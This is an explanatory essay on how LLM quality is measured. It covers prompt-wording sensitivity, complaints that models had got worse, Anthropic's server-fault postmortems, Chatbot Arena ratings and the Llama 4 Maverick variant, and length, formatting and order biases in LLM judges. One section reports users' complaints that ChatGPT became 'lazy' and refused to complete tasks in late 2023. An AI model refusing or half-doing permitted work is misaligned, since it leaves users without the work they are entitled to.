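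A model that answers a prompt consistently may still answer differently when the prompt is reworded. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), researchers asked models to pick and rank 20 genes from the same data, using two prompts with similar meanings. For some models the two lists hardly overlapped, even when each prompt gave very stable lists across repeated runs, so repeating only one of the prompts would not have revealed the problem.

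In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompt wordings and 100 runs of each. Wording accounted for 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were, but only 4% of the variance in how many ideas a model gave. Differences between repeated runs accounted for 11% of the variance in originality and 34% of the variance in the number of ideas. The effect of wording on originality is unsurprising, since some of the prompts asked for originality or gave the model a creative persona. But because the study used only one task, it can't show whether the same wordings would help with a different object or a different kind of task, such as writing a short story.

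### Expert roles

In the largest test of single roles, *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) gave 162 roles to nine open models and asked them 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. No role significantly improved scores compared with using no role, and some lowered them. Models scored only about 0.4 points higher with roles that matched the subject, such as a lawyer for a law question, than with roles that didn't.

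Zheng and colleagues also picked the best role for each question after seeing the answers, and accuracy rose considerably. But choosing the best of 162 attempts would raise accuracy even if the roles had random effects. To benefit, a user would have to know the best role in advance. They tried several ways of predicting it, and most did little better than picking at random.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues got more favourable results with nine open models and 21,575 questions divided into 27 tasks. Depending on the model and the type of role, expert roles helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks. Llama 3.1 70B improved most often, on 37% of tasks, when another model wrote a fairly specific role for each question, such as an expert in ancient history. That is about ten tasks, far more than chance would produce. With even narrower roles, however, Gemma 2 27B got worse on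 22% of tasks, twice as many as it improved on. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because they used different questions and a role written for one question may contain a hint about the answer.

Irrelevant details also affected accuracy. When Luz de Araujo and colleagues told the models they had a certain name or favourite colour, accuracy fell by almost 30 points in the worst case. They tried 12 names and six colours and scored each task by the worst of them, so a typical name or colour would lower accuracy less. Still, a test of "You are Alexander, an expert in maths" should include a version with the name but not the expertise.

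Expert roles may be more useful for tasks other than recalling facts. According to *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), a study called PRISM found that they helped on tasks that depend on a model's training in how to respond, but hurt on tasks that require knowledge. There is less evidence that expert roles improve LLM judges. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 50 judging prompts on six wording features, including phrases such as "You are an expert evaluator", and found that none consistently made different models' scores agree more closely.

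### Sensitivity to wording in newer models

More capable models are still sensitive to wording. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, changed the wording of six multiple-choice tests without changing the correct answers. The table shows how many points accuracy fell under the worst change of each type, averaged over the tests. The "additions" include personas and emotional phrases.

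| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Additions | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These figures exaggerate the typical effect for the same reason that the best of ten stories exaggerates a model's usual quality. Romanou and colleagues also ran each version only once, so they couldn't separate the effect of wording from variation between runs. They estimate that changes in wording account for over a quarter of the variance in correctness for the two commercial models and about half for most of the open ones, but acknowledge that these are upper limits.

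The scoring program can also make models look more sensitive to prompt wording than they are. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) finds that programs that look for an exact answer often miss equivalent answers worded differently, and that much of the sensitivity disappears when an LLM judge does the scoring. This might partly explain why the format instruction helped in Meincke and colleagues' test. If the program misread even one answer in 100, the question would fail the strictest standard but still pass the loosest, where the instruction made no clear difference.

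### Prompt changes that held up

Asking for a chain of thought before the answer helped Claude Opus 4.5 on average. Across six tests, Romanou and colleagues found that it corrected about 2.4 answers for every one it made wrong, although the gains were small on two of the tests. It makes the model write more, so some of the benefit may come from extra computation. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (2024) found that searching systematically for a good prompt worked better than adding "positive thinking" phrases by hand, and that the resulting prompts generalised better.

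In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, Bodner (2026) tested prompt tricks on Jev, a model that sorts texts into categories. With five wordings of each trick and 600 new texts from each of four datasets, personas changed accuracy by −0.3 points (90% interval −1.0 to 0.3) and politeness by −0.1 (−0.5 to 0.4). But the tricks together scored 1.1 points higher than a neutral phrase of the same length (−0.02 to 2.2), so a gain of about a point is still possible. To see how easily a useless edit could look useful, Bodner also ran a loose screening test on 53 edits that added no relevant content, and 12 passed.

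A more substantial change, adding correctly labelled texts similar to the one in question to the prompt, raised Jev's accuracy by 7.7 points (5.6 to 9.9) on new texts from three datasets. On a set of banking questions, the examples corrected 149 of 1,200 answers and spoiled 14, whereas a trick with no average effect spoils as many as it corrects. Unlike "please", examples give the model information about the task, so they can help consistently, but they can also mislead it. When Bodner gave 30% of the stored texts plausible but wrong labels, Jev lost 7.0 points, nearly the whole gain. Of six other models that received correctly labelled examples, four clearly improved, but one lost 14.5 points.

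## Two complaints that a model had got worse: one unconfirmed, one correct

People also share examples to show that a model has got worse, and selection can mislead them in the same way. Suppose a model succeeds at 60% of tasks and never changes, and a million people each give it 20 tasks one week and 20 the next. About 16,000 of them will see at least 15 successes in the first week and at most 9 in the second. Just as many will see an equally large improvement, but they have less reason to post about it.

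A company that reads such posts can't easily tell bad luck from a fault. During an earlier wave of complaints that Claude had become less capable, its developer, Anthropic, said it hadn't changed anything, according to The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not*. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded.

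### Whether GPT-4 wrote less in December

In late 2023 many users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy, and some said it had been refusing to complete tasks since Thanksgiving. One proposed explanation was that the model had learned from human writing that people do less work in December. TechRadar's *AI might take a 'winter break'* credits the idea to Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School.

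Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal-data company UniCourt, tested it on GPT-4 Turbo. According to his summary, which Willison reposted, he sent the model the same request, for code that performs a machine-learning task without libraries, with two different system prompts (instructions that a model receives before the user's message). One gave the month as May and the other as December. The model wrote 477 replies under each. They averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of 5%, and a t-test gave a p-value of about 0.0000002.

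Some headlines overstated the result. Wccftech's *A Statistically Significant Test Proves That OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo is Particularly Lazy* presented it as proof, and TechRadar called the model "about 5% less productive", although a shorter program can do the same job as a longer one.

Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, objected that reply lengths aren't normally distributed, so the t-test was invalid. According to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, Arawjo ran a more suitable test and found no significant difference. CIO Dive reported that other users also had trouble reproducing the result.

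The objection to the t-test is fairly weak. The test compares averages, and averages of 477 replies are close to normally distributed unless a few replies are extremely long. The failed replications matter more, but how much they count against Lynch depends on how many replies each one used. Lynch's figures imply that reply length had a standard deviation of about 630 characters. If the true difference were as large as Lynch found, a repeat with 50 replies per month would have only about a 40% chance of reaching significance. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 140 replies per month.

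Luck is also a poor explanation for Lynch's own result. Even someone who tried 100 prompts and published the best result would get a p-value this low by chance only about once in 44,000 times. The difference was probably real for that prompt, but it may have had nothing to do with holidays. As the tests of "please" and "I order you" showed, small changes of wording can have large effects on single questions. If each month's name shifts the length of a reply slightly in a random direction, December has an even chance of producing shorter replies than May.

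A better test would have used all twelve months and a few hundred different requests, sent in random order so that changes on the servers affected every month equally. December would then have only a one in twelve chance of being the month with the shortest replies by luck. The test would also have to check whether the model finished each task, since users were complaining about unfinished work. The difference Lynch found was too small to explain those complaints, because replies varied so much that a single December reply would be shorter than a single May reply only about 59% of the time.

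The wider complaints may still have been justified. OpenAI acknowledged them and said the laziness wasn't intentional, adding, "Model behavior can be unpredictable, and we're looking into fixing it" (quoted in Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?*). Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley had also reported in July 2023 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had got significantly worse over time in some cases. The claim that the date in the prompt caused the laziness remains unconfirmed.

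### Three faults in Claude's servers

In August 2025 users began to complain about Claude again. Anthropic first thought the complaints might be normal variation, but they became more frequent and persistent. By 30 August it had confirmed that Claude Opus 4.1 had given some users worse answers for 56.5 hours. On 17 September it published McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), which traces the complaints to three separate faults. (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku are Anthropic's large, medium and small models.)

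| Fault | Models affected | Dates in 2025 | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted token probabilities | Opus 4 and 4.1 | 25 to 28 August | Not published |
| Corrupted token probabilities | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September | Not published |
| Faulty top-k | Haiku 3.5 | 25 or 26 August to 4 September | Not published |
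| Faulty top-k | Possibly Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August to 12 September | Not published |

The routing fault sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could read a million tokens at once. Anthropic didn't explain why those servers gave worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change to how it distributed work between servers increased the number of misdirected requests, and the share of requests affected peaked two days later. Anthropic released a fix on 4 September but didn't finish installing it everywhere until 18 September. Customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds were affected much less. The share reached 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

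The fault affected users unevenly, which these small percentages don't show. Routing was "sticky", so someone whose first message went to the wrong server would probably have later messages go there too. Suppose that 1,000 people send 100 requests each and 0.8% of all the requests go wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, most people get at most one bad answer. If routing is completely sticky, eight people get only bad answers and the other 992 are unaffected, so the two groups would give accurate but contradictory accounts of the model. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server during this period.

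The corrupted probabilities came from a configuration mistake on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. An optimisation meant to save time occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should have been very unlikely. A few people who asked questions in English found a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and others got code with obvious syntax errors. Top-p or min-p would not have removed such a token, because the fault had raised its probability.

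### How the sampler lost the most probable token

The top-k fault was in the sampler. Claude's servers use top-p, usually with a threshold of 0.99 or 0.999, so they need to rank tokens by probability. This is slow on TPUs because the model is split across dozens of chips, each holding some of the probabilities. Anthropic therefore used approximate top-k, a faster way to find the most probable tokens. It may make mistakes among the least probable tokens, but these should hardly affect the text.

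In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token at a temperature of zero. The model computed probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to a more precise 32-bit format. As a result, the most probable token could differ from one step to another.

As a simplified example, suppose the top token has a probability of 40.10%, which the 16-bit format rounds to 40.04%. If one step sets a cut-off at the unrounded figure and the next step compares the rounded figure with it, the top token falls below the cut-off and the program discards it.

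Anthropic added a workaround. In August 2025 it rewrote the sampling code to fix the mismatch in precision and removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a different bug, which made approximate top-k return completely wrong results for some models and batch sizes and could drop the most probable token.

In the five-word example, losing "sofa" would do little harm, because "The cat slept on the floor" also works. The damage is greatest when one token has nearly all the probability. In the rainbow definition, "light" had a probability of 98.3% and "sunlight" 1.3%. Without "light", the sampler would pick "sunlight" about three quarters of the time and something less suitable otherwise. In a computer program, the most likely token might be a closing bracket, which has no acceptable substitute. XTC also removes likely tokens, but it keeps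 a token that has nearly all the probability, whereas this bug could remove it.

The bug was hard to catch because, Anthropic found, whether it appeared depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the code that triggered the bug on TPUs gave correct results on CPUs. Anthropic eventually switched to exact top-k, which was no longer much slower, and did more of the arithmetic in 32 bits. It warned that the fix could slightly change which tokens near the top-p threshold are kept, so a few users might benefit from tuning top-p again.

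Anthropic confirmed the bug only for Haiku 3.5. Its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), also lists Sonnet 4 in the entry for 9 September, apparently for the same bug. But Anthropic later failed to reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 and reversed the change there only as a precaution. It's therefore uncertain whether this bug contributed to complaints about Sonnet 4, though the two other faults certainly affected that model.

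### Why the evaluations missed the faults

Anthropic checked changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and speed tests. Its engineers also looked at some outputs themselves, and it released new code to a small group of users or servers first. None of this revealed the decline. Anthropic said one reason was that Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. A model that writes a wrong word and then corrects itself can still get the right final answer, so it can pass a benchmark despite an error that is obvious to a reader.

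An average score can also hide a rare fault. Suppose a model normally completes 80% of tasks, but only 40% when a fault occurs. If the fault affects 0.8% of requests, the average falls by about 0.3 points. An evaluation would need about 250,000 tasks before the fault appeared and as many afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If the fault affects 16% of requests, the average falls by 6.4 points, and about 700 tasks each time would be enough. But an evaluation can't detect the fault, however many tasks it includes, if the test requests never pass through the faulty part of the system. Anthropic has since decided to run evaluations continuously on the servers that customers use, and has developed tests that distinguish working software from broken software more reliably.

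The AI researcher Andrew Ng proposed a standard for judging evaluations (quoted in Willison, 2025). If a skilled human judge finds system A significantly better than system B, the evaluation should score A significantly higher, and if it doesn't, the evaluation needs correcting. Anthropic's evaluations did not meet this standard in August 2025. But the standard depends on the judge comparing both systems fairly. A company that adjusted its evaluations until they matched every popular complaint might have built a benchmark that confirmed the winter-break hypothesis.

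### What made the complaints useful

Anthropic credited "detailed community reports" with helping it identify and isolate the faults. The most informative reports described something that a properly working model almost never does. Suppose a company normally gets about 400 complaints a day that its model seems stupid. That number will vary by about 20 from day to day by chance, so 20 extra complaints mean little. But 20 reports of Thai words in English answers would be clear evidence of a fault, because the usual number is close to zero.

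Reports from many people are stronger evidence than many reports from one person, as long as the people are independent. Once a complaint becomes popular, users who read it start looking for the same failing and may mistake ordinary errors for it. Reports are much less prone to this problem when several people describe the same specific symptom before it is widely known.

Saved outputs mattered because Anthropic's privacy rules restrict engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback. Without examples from users, the engineers often couldn't see the answers that had gone wrong. Reports also helped to show which models a bug affected. After Anthropic reversed the top-k change for Haiku 3.5, it noticed complaints about Opus 3 that fitted the same bug, and reversed the change there too.

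But nobody could have identified the causes from the complaints alone. Three faults with different symptoms overlapped on different models and platforms, so the reports looked like random decline. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's change to its servers. To find the causes, it needed records of which server had handled each request, a short program that reproduced the top-k bug, and reversals of the suspect changes. Some users suspected Anthropic of deliberately lowering quality at busy times to save money. Anthropic denied this, and bad answers alone can't show whether they were deliberate.

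The size of the harm is also unclear from Anthropic's account. The company gives the share of requests affected for only one of the three faults, and doesn't say how much worse the affected answers were. Engineers could measure that by running the same prompts on the faulty and the repaired software, with everything else unchanged, and having blinded judges compare the answers.

### Later complaints about Codex and Claude Code

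In October 2025 OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, its coding agent. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found no single large problem that would explain a steady decline, but did find several smaller ones, along with changes in behaviour that new features had encouraged.

Claude Code users complained again in March and April 2026, and Anthropic again found three causes. It published them in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026):

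- On 4 March it lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before answering, from high to medium. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it changed the program to delete old reasoning from any session left idle for over an hour. The program should have done this once, but a bug made it delete reasoning at every later turn, so Claude forgot why it had made earlier decisions. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
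- On 16 April it told the model to keep its final answers to 100 words or fewer unless a task needed more, and the text between its actions to 25. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic couldn't reproduce the reported problems at first, in its evaluations or in its employees' daily use. Two unrelated changes had made the reasoning bug harder to reproduce. One was an internal experiment with message queues. The other was a change in how the program displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing the versions meant for outside users. The company said that users' feedback and the specific, reproducible examples they posted eventually allowed it to find and fix the problems.

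The lower reasoning effort was a different kind of problem, because Anthropic's tests had already shown that it made answers slightly worse but much faster. Anthropic thought this tradeoff was worthwhile, but users disagreed. Their complaints corrected the company's view of what people wanted, something no accuracy benchmark could have measured.

The evidence about the length instruction is weaker. Weeks of testing before release had shown no decline. Afterwards, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Removing single lines is a well-controlled test, but testing many lines on many evaluations will produce some drops by chance. The same drop on two models makes chance less likely, though testing on a fresh set of tasks would have been a useful check. Removing the instruction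 was sensible anyway, since doing so had little downside.

Even when a decline is real, some of the evidence for it can be unsound. On 12 April BridgeMind, which runs a benchmark of how often models invent facts, announced that Opus 4.6's score had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% and called this proof that Anthropic had weakened the model. VentureBeat reports that the post became one of the main pieces of evidence in the public case against Anthropic. But Anthropic had reversed the first two changes by 12 April and didn't make the third until four days later. None of the three can explain the drop if BridgeMind ran its retest on 12 April, or if it ran the test on any date through Anthropic's programming interface, which the company says was unaffected. To find out what had happened, BridgeMind would have needed to run the same questions several times with the same settings and compare the new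 answers with saved copies of the old ones.

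## Llama 4 and Chatbot Arena: what blind voting settles and what it leaves open

The users who complained about Claude and Codex knew which model they were using, and knowing where a text comes from can change how people rate it.

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, measured this with 30 passages from *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one incident in many styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version of each passage, and 556 people chose which version better matched a named style, such as a sonnet or a dream. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels, and a third saw swapped labels, so GPT-4's text appeared under Queneau's name. Thirteen language models did the same task. The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's text.

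| Judges | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Language models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 points and the models' by 34.3. The models showed the same bias when the labels read only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame doesn't explain it. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports a similar effect in 16 experiments with 27,491 people, who rated creative writing lower when they believed an AI model had written it or helped write it. The average drop was 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross, the business school where one of the researchers works.

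These experiments compared human and machine authors, so they are only indirect evidence about how people rate two samplers or two chatbots. But the participants had no stake in the result. Someone who invented one of the samplers, or pays for one of the chatbots, has more reason to favour its label.

### How Arena turns votes into ratings

On Chatbot Arena, a public website started in 2023, a visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Its operators called it LMArena in 2025 and now call it Arena.

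Arena can't simply rank models by their share of wins, because some face stronger opponents than others. Instead it uses the Bradley-Terry model, which also ranks players in sports. Each model has a strength s, and the probability that voters prefer model A to model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

A program finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. To get the published ratings, it multiplies each strength by 400/ln 10, or about 174, and adds a constant. A lead of 400 points then means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote.

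Suppose model A is rated 1,417 and model B is rated 1,317. The difference in strength is 100/174, or 0.576, so A should win 1 / (1 + exp(−0.576)) = 64% of its battles with B. If model C is rated 1,217, A should beat C 76% of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly. That prediction assumes that a single number can describe each model's strength, so it can fail if, for example, A beats B mainly on coding questions and B beats C mainly on poems.

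### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model with downloadable weights. Its announcement, which Willison reposted, praised Maverick's performance relative to its cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of the models, advises readers to keep this score separate from the benchmark results Meta published for the released model.

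The experimental version was a different model from the one people could download. LMArena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the experimental one to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then tested the released version. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been available for some time. The article also quotes a user who found the released version in 32nd place.

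Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena hadn't specifically forbidden customised versions and that Meta had labelled this one "Experimental". A Meta spokesperson, quoted by AiNews, called it "a chat optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LM Arena". But Meta used the score to advertise Maverick and didn't warn readers that the model they could download might score differently.

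The votes were good evidence that visitors liked the experimental version's answers. Blinding worked as intended, because voters didn't see Meta's name. The mistake was to treat the experimental version's score as evidence about the version Meta released.

### Choosing among private variants

Meta had also tested many other versions. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, sampled battles on the site from January to March 2025 and found 27 unreleased variants from Meta and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 including those on the separate leaderboard for questions about images. LMArena privately gave each company the scores of its own variants, and the company could release the best one and leave the rest unpublished. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google and also submits models to the site.

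The highest of many scores is partly luck, as is the best of ten stories. To measure this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model under different names, then two different variants of a larger model. They also simulated larger numbers of variants. The table converts each rating difference into the head-to-head win rate it implies.

| Comparison | Difference in points | Implied win rate |
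|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 17 | 52.4% |
| Two variants of Aya-Vision-32B | 38 | 55.4% |
| Simulation, best of 20 variants | about 50 | 57.1% |
| Simulation, best of 10 variants | about 100 | 64.0% |
| Arena's estimate, 50 variants with 3,000 votes | about 11 | 51.6% |

The two simulated figures are inconsistent, since the best of 20 should gain more than the best of 10. The first comes from the main text of the paper and the second from its summary of the findings. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily and that this spread determines the result. The objection is sound, because a gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, while a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires only 27.

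Arena also argued, correctly, that the identical copies' scores didn't really differ because their confidence intervals overlapped. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that submitted both copies and published the higher score would still have gained places by luck. Four other models ranked between the two copies, and given the published intervals, two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time.

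Arena's own estimate of that luck is reasonable. After n votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The best of 27 equally good variants would then score about 13 points too high on average. With 1,000 votes each, the minimum Arena requires, this bias would be 22 points. Arena says the bias disappears as new votes arrive, but this happens slowly if the old votes still count. If a variant receives 3,000 votes before the company chooses it and 3,000 after, half the bias remains. Arena could remove all of it by counting only votes cast after the choice.

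Luck therefore matters little when variants get thousands of votes, and real differences between variants can matter more. The two variants of the larger Cohere model were 38 points apart, with nine models ranked between them. Two equally good models would show a gap that large only about 3% of the time. Arena considers it a benefit that private testing helps companies find their best models. Users benefit if the company releases the winning variant and the votes reflect what users need. Meta didn't release the Llama 4 variant whose score it advertised.

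Singh and colleagues also worried that companies could train on the prompts and votes they collect through private tests. In an experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, and its win rate on the ArenaHard benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an LLM judge, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model would gain with human voters. But the model improved little on other tasks, which suggests it had learned to suit this kind of test.

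### Changes to Arena's rules

The two sides disagreed about whether every company had the same opportunity to test private variants. Singh and colleagues found none from academic laboratories and suspected that only some companies knew they could test several at once. Arena answered that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that anyone could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed. But it also promised to state this explicitly in a future version of the policy, so some developers may well not have known.

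Arena has since changed several rules, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In July 2025 it strengthened its filter for conversations in which users tried to identify the model, for example by asking its name. Such conversations accounted for less than 4% of votes. The filter helps keep the voting blind, but it can't stop a regular visitor from recognising a model by its style. Since September 2025, Arena has marked a model's score as preliminary if the model was tested anonymously before its release. The mark stays until enough new votes come in.

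The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also deals with the confusion over Llama 4. The leaderboard includes only models that the public can use. A company that wants a score shortly before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the score if the released model differs from the one tested.

Arena still lets companies test several variants and gives them the results privately. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every score and limiting each company to, for example, three variants at a time, but Arena has adopted neither proposal. According to LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*, Arena had run over 300 pre-release tests by the time it had evaluated more than 400 public models. Leaderboard readers can't tell how many of those tests preceded a particular score.

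### What voters reward

LMArena published more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental version of Maverick. Maverick's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals' and often contained emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). A blinded voter can prefer such an answer for its appearance, just as the raters who preferred XTC's stories may have liked their extra variety.

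Arena had already developed a correction, called style control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add a term for style to the rating formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B + γz)))

Here z measures how much the two answers differ in a feature such as length, and γ measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. Suppose that models A and B are equally strong but A's answers are always longer, so that γz is 0.2. A will win 55% of the votes. The original formula would rate A about 35 points higher, while the new one gives both models the same rating because the γz term accounts for the effect of length.

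For length, z is based on the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens count as nearly equal, but answers of 20 and 40 tokens don't. Li and colleagues also controlled for headers, lists and bold text, which chatbots usually write in Markdown, a simple formatting notation. With these controls, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

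In April 2025 Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emoji and emotional tone to the features. Length had a coefficient of 0.238, while headers, the next strongest formatting feature, had one of only 0.029. The experimental Maverick dropped in rank. The coefficient for emoji was almost zero (−0.004), so they probably weren't what won the votes, although they attracted much of the attention in the Llama 4 affair.

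The largest recent test of style control, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), uses 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website that works much like Chatbot Arena. It estimates the effects of formatting, length and language together. The table shows how the odds of winning changed when one answer exceeded the other by one standard deviation in a feature, and how that would change a 50% chance of winning.

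| Feature | Change in odds | Win rate, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of words | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| Bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| Headers | +6.8% | 51.6% |
| Emoji | +3.3% | 50.8% |
| Lists | +1.7% (not significant) | 50.4% |

Word variety is the average share of distinct words within a 50-word stretch, which hardly depends on answer length. Each effect is small, but a model that uses heavy formatting in every answer benefits in every battle, and many models have similar ratings. Applying all the controls moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. Length mattered much less here than in Arena's analysis, perhaps because the two teams measured the features differently and their voters spoke different languages.

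If style control removes a bias, the corrected rankings should agree better with other tests. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, for the 38 models that appeared in both. The correlation, which would be 1 if the two orders were identical, was 0.72 without controls, 0.70 with controls for formatting and 0.64 with all the controls. Controlling for formatting also lowered the correlation with each of six other benchmarks. None of these reductions was statistically significant, so the uncorrected ranking isn't clearly better, but there is no sign that style control brings the ranking closer to models' abilities.

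One reason may be that style and substance go together. A longer answer may be more complete, and a capable model may use a list where it makes an explanation clearer. Style control then removes part of what makes an answer good. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say they want to run randomised trials in which people compare two versions of the same answer that differ only in formatting. Until someone does this on a large scale, the most useful practice is to publish both rankings, as Zilinskas and colleagues recommend. Arena shows the style-controlled ranking by default, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*.

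### Length, formatting and order with LLM judges

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five LLM judges on pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown and the other in plain prose. In another 50 pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other without being better. A fair judge would call every pair a tie. Each score below is the percentage of pairs in which the judge preferred the Markdown or longer answer, minus the percentage in which it preferred the other.

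| Judge | Preference for Markdown | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +76 | +40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +72 | +24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +68 | −12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +40 | +44 |
| GPT-4o | +10 | −4 |

Two people judged 30 of the formatting pairs and chose Markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four judges 73% to 97%. Thirty pairs are too few to show whether people mildly prefer Markdown, but four of the judges clearly had a stronger preference for it. Soumik concludes that Claude prefers concise answers, though a score of −12 is a difference of only six pairs. All five judges usually recognised when a longer answer was more complete, picking it over a cut-off version in at least 88% of cases.

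Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, found that length affected LLM judges' choices even when the difference was small. Four models summarised 200 newspaper articles, and four LLM judges compared the summaries. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons, although winners and losers differed by only about 13 words on average. The researchers then had a program count the words and send each summary back for revision until it was close to a set length. The longer summary then won 57%, with an average difference of about one word.

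Setting the length in advance corrects for length more directly than adjusting the results afterwards. Length-controlled win rates, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024 for LLM-judged comparisons, adjust the results afterwards by regression, as style control does. They have the same weakness, because the regression doesn't distinguish padded answers from thorough ones. A fixed length prevents padding, but it may also penalise a method whose advantage is producing longer answers when they are useful.

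The order of the answers can matter too. Soumik found almost no effect of position when judges saw two identical texts and could declare a tie. Zarei and colleagues showed each pair of summaries in both orders and made the judge choose one. Between 24% and 53% of the verdicts reversed when the order changed, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. At its worst, DeepSeek V3.1 reversed its verdict slightly more often than the 50% expected from a coin toss, almost always because it chose whichever summary came first. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

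Human voters can also favour an answer because of its position. In May 2026 Arena reported a bias towards the left-hand answer in battles it had inserted into ordinary chats, and added a term to its formula to correct for this. On Compar:IA, however, the model labelled A won 49.9% of votes, so its position had no visible effect.

Showing the answers in random order stops position from favouring one method, but it also shrinks the measured difference between methods. Suppose a judge can tell the answers apart in 70% of pairs and prefers method A in 70% of those, but decides the other 30% of pairs by position. With random order, A's overall win rate falls to 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 50% = 64%. Showing the judge each pair in both orders identifies the pairs decided by position, which the researcher can count as ties.

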